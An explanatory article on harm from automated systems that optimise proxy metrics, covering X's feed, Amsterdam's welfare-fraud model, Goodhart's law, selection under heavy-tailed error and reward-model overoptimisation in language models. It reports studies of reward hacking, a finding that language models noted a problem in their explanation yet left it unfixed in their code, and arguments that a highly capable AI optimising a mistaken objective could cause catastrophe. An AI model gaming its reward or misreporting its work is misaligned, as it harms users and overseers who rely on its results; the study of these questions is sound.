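# Harm from automated systems that optimise proxy metrics without malice

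## What it means to optimise a proxy

Software that orders a social media feed, scores a benefit claim or grades a written answer usually maximises a number that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. When the number stops tracking that thing, people can suffer even though nobody intended it. On X (formerly Twitter), a user who replied angrily to an infuriating post used to get more posts like it, because the ranking software counted a reply as a sign of interest. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

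The *goal* in this case is a feed that users find worth reading. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity used in place of the goal, here the number of replies, likes and reposts a post gets. *Optimisation* means choosing, by training or ranking, whatever makes a number as high as possible. The *label* is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, such as whether a given user replied to a given post.

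Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, used data from autumn 2024 to compare the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users named in a survey. Posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow were broadly in line with their values (average rank correlation of 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted leaned slightly the other way (−0.15). The study did not test whether replies cause the mismatch, but Bier's remark makes it likely that they are part of the explanation.

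*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research, gives an exact condition for a faulty proxy. Let r\*(x, y) be the true worth of an output y in a situation x, and r̃(x, y) the score the proxy assigns. The proxy is misspecified if it does not preserve the order of preference given by r\*. For example, a proxy that rates every post in a feed ten points too high does no harm because the order stays the same, but one that rates an infuriating post above a better one is misspecified. In a system with a cut-off, even a uniform error can change the outcome, because ten extra points can put a person above the threshold.

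### From a goal to a decision

An institution that turns a goal into an automated decision has to choose what to measure, what to predict, how to convert the predictions into a ranking or a threshold, and what to do with the people ranked. The same four choices lie behind products that otherwise have little in common. Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, is useful to compare with X's feed because the city released its code and internal papers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses these materials, and the city describes the model in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) gives a plain account of the feed.

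| | X's "For You" feed | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Posts that users value, and users who keep coming back | Fewer unlawful payments and fewer needless investigations |
| What to measure | Likes, reposts, replies, reading time | Housing, income, assets and earlier benefits; files from past investigations |
| What to predict | Whether this user will react to this post, and how | Whether an application is "investigation-worthy" |
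| Ranking or threshold | Predicted reactions, each with its own weight | A risk score above 0.56 |
| What happens next | High-scoring posts fill the feed, and reactions to them feed later predictions | An enforcement employee checks the flagged application and may open a full investigation |
| Described by | Epstein and colleagues; Stanford HAI | Lighthouse Reports; the Algorithm Register |

A feed ranks posts for a person, whereas a fraud score ranks people's applications, so the last choice matters much more in Amsterdam. A flag could lead investigators to ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, though it did not automatically reject anyone.

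Much of the trouble comes from the label a model is trained to predict. Smart Check's designers wanted to find applications with something wrong in them, but they had files from past investigations, and the city admitted that its way of labelling them left room for subjective interpretation. A model trained on such files partly learns what earlier caseworkers found suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the US food-benefit programme, used a firmer label: whether the benefit paid differed from the correct amount by more than the year's tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. That label rests on a later review of the case. But it does not mean fraud, since underpayments also count, and even cases with a high risk score may contain no error.

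Data scientists seldom have the label they want. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they used whatever outcomes their records contained. They wanted a label to be valid, meaning that it captures the intended concept, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and feasible to build with the resources they had. When a candidate label failed on any of these five criteria, they would swap it for another.

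A goal can change a great deal as people turn it into something a system can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a data science team at CarCorp, a pseudonym for a company that supplied car dealers with leads, meaning the details of possible buyers. The company wanted to stop dealers from leaving, which the business team took to mean improving "lead quality". The first attempt at a proxy relied on the dealers' own decisions, and the task then became sorting buyers by whether their credit score exceeded 500. Each step is easy to defend, but probably no one would have named a credit score above 500 as the goal at the start.

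Language models now make some of these choices, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests how well. It gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past interventions had affected some of the recorded outcomes. For example, staff who screen reports about children want to know how a child would fare if nobody stepped in, but the records include children whom an investigation helped. A model fitted to all the records can therefore predict them accurately and still rate cases as low-risk that went well because someone intervened. The decision calls for E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for someone with features X, but the naive code estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever staff decided.

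One remedy is to train only on people who received no intervention, which works if the recorded features cover everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Without guidance in the prompt, the five newest models wrote code that targeted the right quantity in 78% of employment responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised the rate to 99–100%. In 57% of the unguided child-welfare responses, the models acknowledged the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. Analysts tend to accept an AI's choice of measure, so they may not catch the problem themselves. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which 92% of experts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favour.

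A system with a decent label can still fail if its cut-off is set badly. More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas city staff working by hand had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on those cases will tend to score beneficiaries too high. After the city's 2023 pilot, Lighthouse Reports judged that the 0.56 threshold had probably been too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it.

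### Three kinds of proxy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty proxies by what is wrong with them and used city traffic to explain the differences. One kind of faulty proxy leaves out part of the goal. Suppose a city wants less congestion but monitors only its highways, because watching every road costs too much. Anything that pushes cars onto local streets then looks like an improvement.

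A proxy may instead include everything that matters but give some of it the wrong weight. If the city cares about commuting time and about hard acceleration, which raises emissions, a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will favour fast, dirty traffic. X's feed seems to have had this fault. Code published by the company in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Yet Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts correlated with users' stated values (0.22 to 0.41), while replies barely did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies made up 6.8% of the reactions recorded. According to Bier, X changed the weighting in July 2026 to multiply the reply prediction by 15 when the post comes from a friend, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

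Other proxies *merely correlate* with the goal, as average vehicle speed usually does with short commutes. Elon Musk, X's owner, described one in September 2024, in remarks reported by NDTV. He wrote that the feed treats forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, and that if the real reason was outrage, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that".

The same kind of proxy looks harsher in a scoring system. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the formula for a score that sorted students by their supposed risk of holding a grant improperly. The formula used no information about what a student had done. It added two numbers, based on the student's age and distance from the parental home, and multiplied the sum by a factor for type of education. The factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 1.0 for higher professional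 education. If age and distance together gave 70 points, a student at the lowest vocational levels scored 84, inside the "very high risk" band that began at 80, while a student in higher professional education scored 70, one band lower.

Some kinds of faulty proxy may be more dangerous than others. Pan and colleagues trained software agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. In five cases, performance on the true objective fell as the agents became more capable. This happened with only one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, but with three of the four that substituted a different quantity. Nine simulated cases are far too few to establish that the kinds differ, and one video game proxy that had seemed harmless also did damage once the agent trained for longer.

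### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and proxy failure

The observation that measures become unreliable under pressure is older than machine learning. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been developing a similar idea since about 1969. His best-known wording comes from a 1976 paper that a journal published in 1979: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

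The wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on British universities, and it builds on a formula that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. It drops Goodhart's "tend to" and the second half of Campbell's statement, which bears most directly on harm. Goodhart was worried that the indicator would stop being informative, and Campbell added that the schooling, policing or welfare behind it would also get worse.

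John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, grouped these sayings under the name *proxy failure*. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people began to breed rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats.

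John and colleagues use the term *regulator* for anything that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy, and they apply both terms broadly. In management, a company rewards departments for quarterly figures rather than long-run value. In biology, a peahen chooses a mate by his plumage, a proxy for the fitness of her offspring, and newborn marsupials compete to find a teat, so their speed serves as a proxy for their quality. In machine learning, videos compete for places in a feed based on clicks and time on the platform rather than how entertaining they are. Since videos have no intentions and peacocks do not plan their tails, John and colleagues conclude that proxy failure does not require cheating or awareness, let alone hostility.

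Proxy failure also requires that the proxy have consequences for the agents and that there be ways of raising it that do not serve the goal, as breeding rats raised the count of tails. Even then, John and colleagues claim only that there is a pressure towards proxy failure, which other forces can hold in check. A company whose internal figures stop tracking profit may go out of business, and animals cannot fake some signals because these are too closely tied to the quality they advertise. John and colleagues therefore use the term for any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. For studying harm, it is more useful to restrict the term to cases where raising the proxy lowers the goal, because a proxy that has merely become less informative may hurt nobody.

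### Why institutions use proxies anyway

John and colleagues give three reasons why pursuing a goal directly, without a proxy, rarely works. First, many goals can't be observed. Nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, let alone work out how much each resident contributed to reducing them. Second, nobody can foresee every situation in which the proxy will be used. Third, a system that must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which in practice means reducing many considerations to a single number.

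In feeds, cost is another reason to use a proxy. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to someone, whether the user, the company or others. They compare it with user surveys and ratings by paid annotators, which can measure value more directly. But a platform can ask its users only a limited number of questions, and annotators cost money. Ordinary use produces clicks and replies in quantities many orders of magnitude larger. Some platforms try to combine the directness of surveys with the scale of engagement data by training a model to predict how each user would answer a survey, which Stray and colleagues regard as promising. These predictions are still proxies, and platforms have to keep checking them against real answers.

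Institutions that don't use a score usually rely on a judge's discretion, a caseworker's hunch or a rule about who goes first, and those can miss the goal too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) presents mixed evidence on what happens when institutions bring in predictive tools. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the students got advice as well as predictions. A dropout-warning system in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after judges began to use risk scores, but wider criminal justice reforms were under way, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the scores explain. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes.

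A proxy can improve on unaided judgement, and a trial can show whether it does in a given office. Amsterdam ran one in 2023 with Smart Check, and the city still states in its Algorithm Register that the system can tell which applications deserve investigation better than a member of staff. Lighthouse Reports found that during the pilot the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

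## Why pushing a proxy further can make things worse

Smart Check never showed much benefit, but other proxies work at first and do damage only when someone pushes them harder. Maximising a proxy can take resources away from whatever it leaves out. Strict selection on a score can pick out measurement errors. People can also change their behaviour to suit the measure, so that it no longer indicates what it used to.

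### What the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. The goal rises with every feature. Each feature uses limited resources, so a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves some out, usually because they are hard to measure.

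Their example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is scored as a number, and the goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the numbers can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

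Suppose the feed starts at 3 on each of the two measured features and 5 on each of the two unmeasured ones, diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no feature can fall below zero. The squares add up to 68, below the limit of 100, so the system can raise both measured features to 5 without lowering the others. The total is now 20, the best possible. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by lowering diversity and well-being. When both reach zero, the measured features are at about 7.07 each and the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

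Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when a system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every unmeasured feature falls to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it to raise the proxy further, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy ignores it, so the proxy's value stays the same.
2. Every feature costs something, so the new state is cheaper and some of the budget is free.
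3. Spend the freed budget on a small increase in a measured feature.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, so the original state did not maximise it after all.

The same steps apply to every unmeasured feature, so all of them must end at their minimum values. The proof depends on the features competing for a shared budget, not on how important the neglected ones are.

The theorem also doesn't require the goal to rise with the measured features. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, that the theorem therefore covers proxies that merely correlate with the goal. If people care only about x and the system maximises only y, x falls to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

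### When the result is worse than the starting point

People aren't necessarily worse off when some features are at their minimum values, as a two-feature example from Neth shows. The features are happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, but the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can be below zero. The best feasible point is about (3.32, 3.32), where the goal is 6.64. The table shows one possible path starting at (3, 3).

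| Stage | x | y | Cost (at most 20) | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spend the spare budget on x | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Give up some y for more x | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as much to produce as the one before, so the trades get worse as x grows. In the last stage, the system gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness. Yet a world that starts at (2, 2), with a goal value of 4, also ends at 4.25, slightly ahead of where it started.

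Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which maximising an incomplete proxy becomes harmful, and settled on one that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least that level is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings the goal below that level. They proved that the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can drive the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of an unmeasured feature is low enough.

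Neth finds the condition too weak because of that proviso. Compactness holds in the example above, but the world that starts at (2, 2) still gains, because the loss stops when beauty reaches zero. He also finds the condition too strong, because it rules out any goal whose value has a lower bound. With such a goal, a low enough level admits every feasible state, so features can fall without limit (leaving the floors aside, as the condition does). But proxies can fail even when the harm is limited. If x + y is replaced with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order, maximising x still ends in the same bad corner.

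He proposes two other conditions. S is the set of feasible states, K is the set of unmeasured features, and bₖ is the floor of feature k.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. For every s in S that maximises U, there is a k in K with sₖ > bₖ.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it hits the floor is worse than today. With s⁰ for the present state, there is a k in K such that s⁰ₖ > bₖ, and U(s⁰) > U(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ.

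Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy cannot reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, it leads to a state worse than the present. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. A feasible state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3), 6, but more than the value of the other starting point, 4.

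Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Publishing more papers may be worth some loss of significance per paper. But if no number of trivial papers could make up for losing significance altogether, the department will end up doing worse research than when it started.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. In the theorem, the unmeasured features have already fallen to their minimum values, and the condition is that such states are worse than today's. Its value is practical, because an institution can use it to look for something it does not measure whose complete loss would outweigh any gain.

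All of these results describe where maximisation ends in the long run, but not how fast it gets there, and Neth accepts that estimating the speed would require further assumptions about the path. A system may stop while the goal is still rising, or an institution may change the proxy in time, which is one of the remedies he considers. The basic model also leaves out uncertainty and outside events. However, a bad proxy can lower the goal from the first step.

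### Selecting on a score that contains errors

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still mislead, because measurements contain errors. Write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. Suppose both follow standard normal distributions (the familiar bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1) and are independent of each other. Someone searches through a great many candidates and finds one with a measured score of 4. The expected value of its goal is

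E[G | M = 4] = 4 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

If a score is the sum of the goal value and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. The other half of the score is luck. If the error's variance were three times the goal's, the expected goal value would be only 1. This is disappointing but does no damage, because a higher score still predicts a higher goal value. With equal variances, a candidate that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3.

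Selecting more strictly on a proxy can stop helping when the proxy's error has a *heavy tail*, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the goal's tail is much lighter, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error in scoring a candidate of ordinary quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the goal and error are also independent, the expected goal value of everything above a threshold falls back to the plain average as the threshold rises, so in the limit selection does no better than drawing at random. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising the expected goal value indefinitely.

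*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and true quality 0.4, but it triggers a spurious part of the proxy score. The proxy scores for the three are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare bad one first.

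When a system draws a single output, the average quality is 0.74. If it draws five and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because it usually keeps the better of the two common outputs. With a hundred draws, the bad output appears at least once in 87% of cases, and the average quality falls to 0.47. A test with five draws would have suggested that the proxy was good.

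El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and measured with errors that follow a power law, a standard kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply, back to its value with no selection. From such cases they derive a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller share than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can do harm, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. Under this rule, the strictest safe selection is the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9 and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

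If the errors are normally distributed, an institution can push a proxy much further. By the formula for that case, a correlation of 0.99 would allow it to select about one candidate in fifty billion before the measure stopped tracking the goal. A high correlation in past data is therefore not enough to determine how hard an institution can push, because the limit depends on rare extreme errors, about which ordinary data contain the least information.

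These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which often isn't true. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases and sorts the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold on the measure rises.

| Outcome | What happens under ever stricter selection | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
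| Benign | The measure stops being informative among top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal with larger variance than a normal error, independent or not |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below a level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the goal is lowest |

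In one example of the strong outcome, the goal is never negative and averages 1. The error follows a power law with minimum η and exponent b, and it tends to be large when the goal is small. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is then about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹. With η = 1 and m = 10, this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. Choosing at random would give 1, so selection makes the result much worse than no selection at all. The larger exponent gives the error a lighter tail, yet the expected goal falls faster, so the link between error and goal can matter more than the weight of the tail.

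This is one constructed case, but X's feed may be a real example. If the posts that users least wanted to see drew the most replies, the proxy's errors were largest for the posts that served the goal least.

There is little evidence so far on whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also scored 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. This suggests that the two models' errors are light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorems also assume that the errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt.

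*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a proxy which wrongly gives a mediocre output a very low score can speed up training, because a system trained on accurate scores may spend longer on the mediocre output before it finds a good one. Giving a bad output a middling score can slow learning, even if the system does not game the proxy. A gap between proxy and goal therefore does not prove harm, since its effect depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges.

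### Rise and fall in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how optimising a proxy can start to make results worse. Developers often tune a language model to score well with a reward model, but it was unclear how far they could take this before people liked the results less. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so one large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for them. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these comparisons were used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

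They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes step by step to produce answers with higher proxy scores. As a yardstick for the amount of optimisation they took d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

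- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β the damage that sets in later. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then fit the results of a new test with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

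Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, a term from a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for them are unreliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the score could not have caused the fall, because under such noise the expected value of the goal always rises with the score.

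A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Optimising too far can therefore make a system worse even when nobody has written down an explicit score for it to maximise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, the data contain no more information to guide optimisation, and going further risks overshooting. Because logarithms grow slowly, more data raises this limit only slightly.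 Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. Their experiments also used a model in place of people, in this case a much larger gold model, and this dependence on data accounted for between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gain.

Optimising a faulty proxy does not always improve the true reward at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty proxies in a small numerical model. One overrates bad outputs that are rare, and the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The true reward declines from the start under the same kind of optimisation when the proxy instead overrates a bad output that is already common.

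In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an optimiser far more capable than any person, with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They assume that almost all possible outcomes are much worse than the present world, and that a designer can convey only a limited amount of information about what is desirable. Under these conditions, full optimisation ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe, because it takes great competence to rearrange the world around a mistaken objective. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. They also prove that limiting capability to the right level gives good outcomes, not just safe ones. This matches the finding by Gao and colleagues that outcomes are best at an intermediate level of optimisation. How far these results apply to actual systems depends on how far the assumptions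 hold.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the peak in advance for general-purpose AI, and that the strong Goodhart outcome is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, given the light tails that Kwa and colleagues observed. The first is harder to dismiss. Gao and colleagues could draw their curves because they had the gold score, and a company that had such a score for human preferences would not need a proxy.

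### When people adapt to the measure

In the models so far, the candidates stay the same while the system chooses among them, but people often change their behaviour in response to what is rewarded. A rat's tail was good evidence of a dead rat until Hanoi began paying for tails, and no study of earlier tails could have revealed the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point to a 2020 model by Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself, in which a regulator predicts something about people from features that those people can alter to get a better decision. If everyone could inflate their score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, though more people would pass a fixed cut-off. In practice, some people can inflate their scores much more easily than others. They move up the ranking, and people who cannot or will not do the same move down, although nothing about them has changed. For example,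 teachers can drill pupils for a test, and creators can shape their posts to suit a feed.

People may also change without meaning to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose taste drifts towards whatever a recommender system has shown them. After each item, the user says whether they would have liked a higher or lower value of some quality, and the system adjusts the next item by a step whose size its designers choose. The simulated designers judge each step size by how closely the items would match the user's taste over 100 rounds. They know the user's original taste exactly, but they think the user is ten times harder to sway than the user really is.

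Across 100,000 step sizes, the designers' estimate of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the true figure, which many people would accept as good validation. The step size with the highest estimate, 0.19, had an estimated satisfaction of 61,099 but a true satisfaction of 986, while a step size of 0.31 would have achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real platforms. But it does expose a weakness in the common practice of testing recommender systems on stored data, which comes from people whom the system has not yet influenced.

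## Indifference and hostility

Every kind of damage described so far can happen while a system takes no account of the people it affects. It does not have to be set against them. To state the difference exactly, suppose that a system chooses whichever option has the highest value of

P + λW,

where P is the proxy, W is the welfare of the person affected, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight the system gives to that welfare. *Indifference* is λ = 0, which means that the person's welfare counts neither for nor against an option. *Hostility* is λ below 0, so that harm to the person counts as a gain. When λ is above 0, the system has some *concern* for the person.

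Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who study conflict between AI systems, call the hostile case *spite* in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. A spiteful agent wants, at least in some circumstances, to stop others from getting what they want, even when this serves no further aim.

### A worked example

The numbers below are hypothetical. A system has four options, and the last three columns show each option's score under three values of λ.

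| Option | P | W | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = −0.5 | Score if λ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 10 | +5 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 9 | −20 | 9 | 19 | −1 |
| D | 11 | −20 | 11 | 21 | 1 |

An indifferent system (λ = 0) and a hostile one (λ = −0.5) both pick D, so an observer cannot tell from the harm alone which kind of system caused it. If D is removed, the indifferent system picks A or B, which tie, while the hostile one picks C, accepting a lower proxy score to do harm. A system with λ = +0.5 picks B whether or not D is available.

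The difference affects how easily the harm can be stopped. Suppose D is back on the list and engineers add a harmless option with W = 0. The indifferent system switches to the new option when that option's P is above 11, but the hostile system switches only when it is above 21, because the harm in D adds ten points to how the hostile system ranks D.

The two systems also differ in whom they harm. Suppose that harming a person the system has no dealings with would lower its proxy score by one point and the person's welfare by 20. The indifferent system would leave that person alone, because it would lose a point and gain nothing. The hostile system would have a net gain of nine points, so it has a reason to seek out people to harm.

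Penalising harm works much better against indifference than against hostility. If a regulator deducts slightly more than 0.05 points of proxy per unit of harm, the indifferent system moves from D to B. The hostile system moves to B only when the penalty exceeds 1 point, twenty times as much, and at penalties between about 0.57 and 1 it moves only as far as A. The threat of a destructive conflict also deters a hostile system less, for the same reason. According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a spiteful agent is less averse to conflict that destroys resources on both sides, because it values the other side's losses.

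Suppose a fixed limit on harm forbids any option with W below −5. The hostile system takes A, which is right at the limit, while the indifferent system has no reason to prefer A to B. But an indifferent system will also go up to the limit whenever harm happens to raise the proxy.

### Neither hatred nor love

The contrast between good will, ill will and indifference is older than the debate about AI. In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will and blame, Strawson (1963) used the term *reactive attitudes* for responses such as gratitude and resentment, which depend on how other people regard us. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident while trying to help, in "contemptuous disregard" of your existence, or out of a wish to injure you. But you will resent the disregard and the malice in a way that you won't resent the accident. Strawson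 argued that people demand some good will from each other, or at least the absence of ill will and of "indifferent disregard".

Writers on AI risk used the idea of indifference to explain how a machine could do enormous harm without having any feelings about people. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI with the technology to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but it can use your atoms for something else.

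He later restated the point in terms of opportunity cost, saying that an AI that maximises the number of paperclips makes fewer of them if it leaves you alive. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to each claim in the list where this appeared, and agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". In the worked example, B is the option that leaves the person unharmed, and it gives the system one point less than D. The 25-unit difference in welfare between the two options does not affect an indifferent system's choice.

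In a 2014 remark that Neth quotes, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why neglect can become so severe. He said that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. The theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalises this remark for features that compete for a budget.

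Russell qualified his remark with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to the remark, accepts that it is likely to hold when a system pushes some variables to unusual values by maximising or minimising them. It may not hold when the variables only have to take plausible values. Russell's warning therefore fits a fraud score designed to find as many suspicious files as possible better than one designed to find a set number.

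*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that a highly competent machine is enough to cause catastrophe if the people who give it a fixed objective cannot fully specify what they want. The machine does not need to become conscious or form its own aims. Russell proposes machines that pursue human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would generally act in "minimally invasive" ways, because it would avoid changing things whose value it does not know. In the formula, this machine has λ above 0 and has to learn W, whereas an indifferent machine has no use for information about W.

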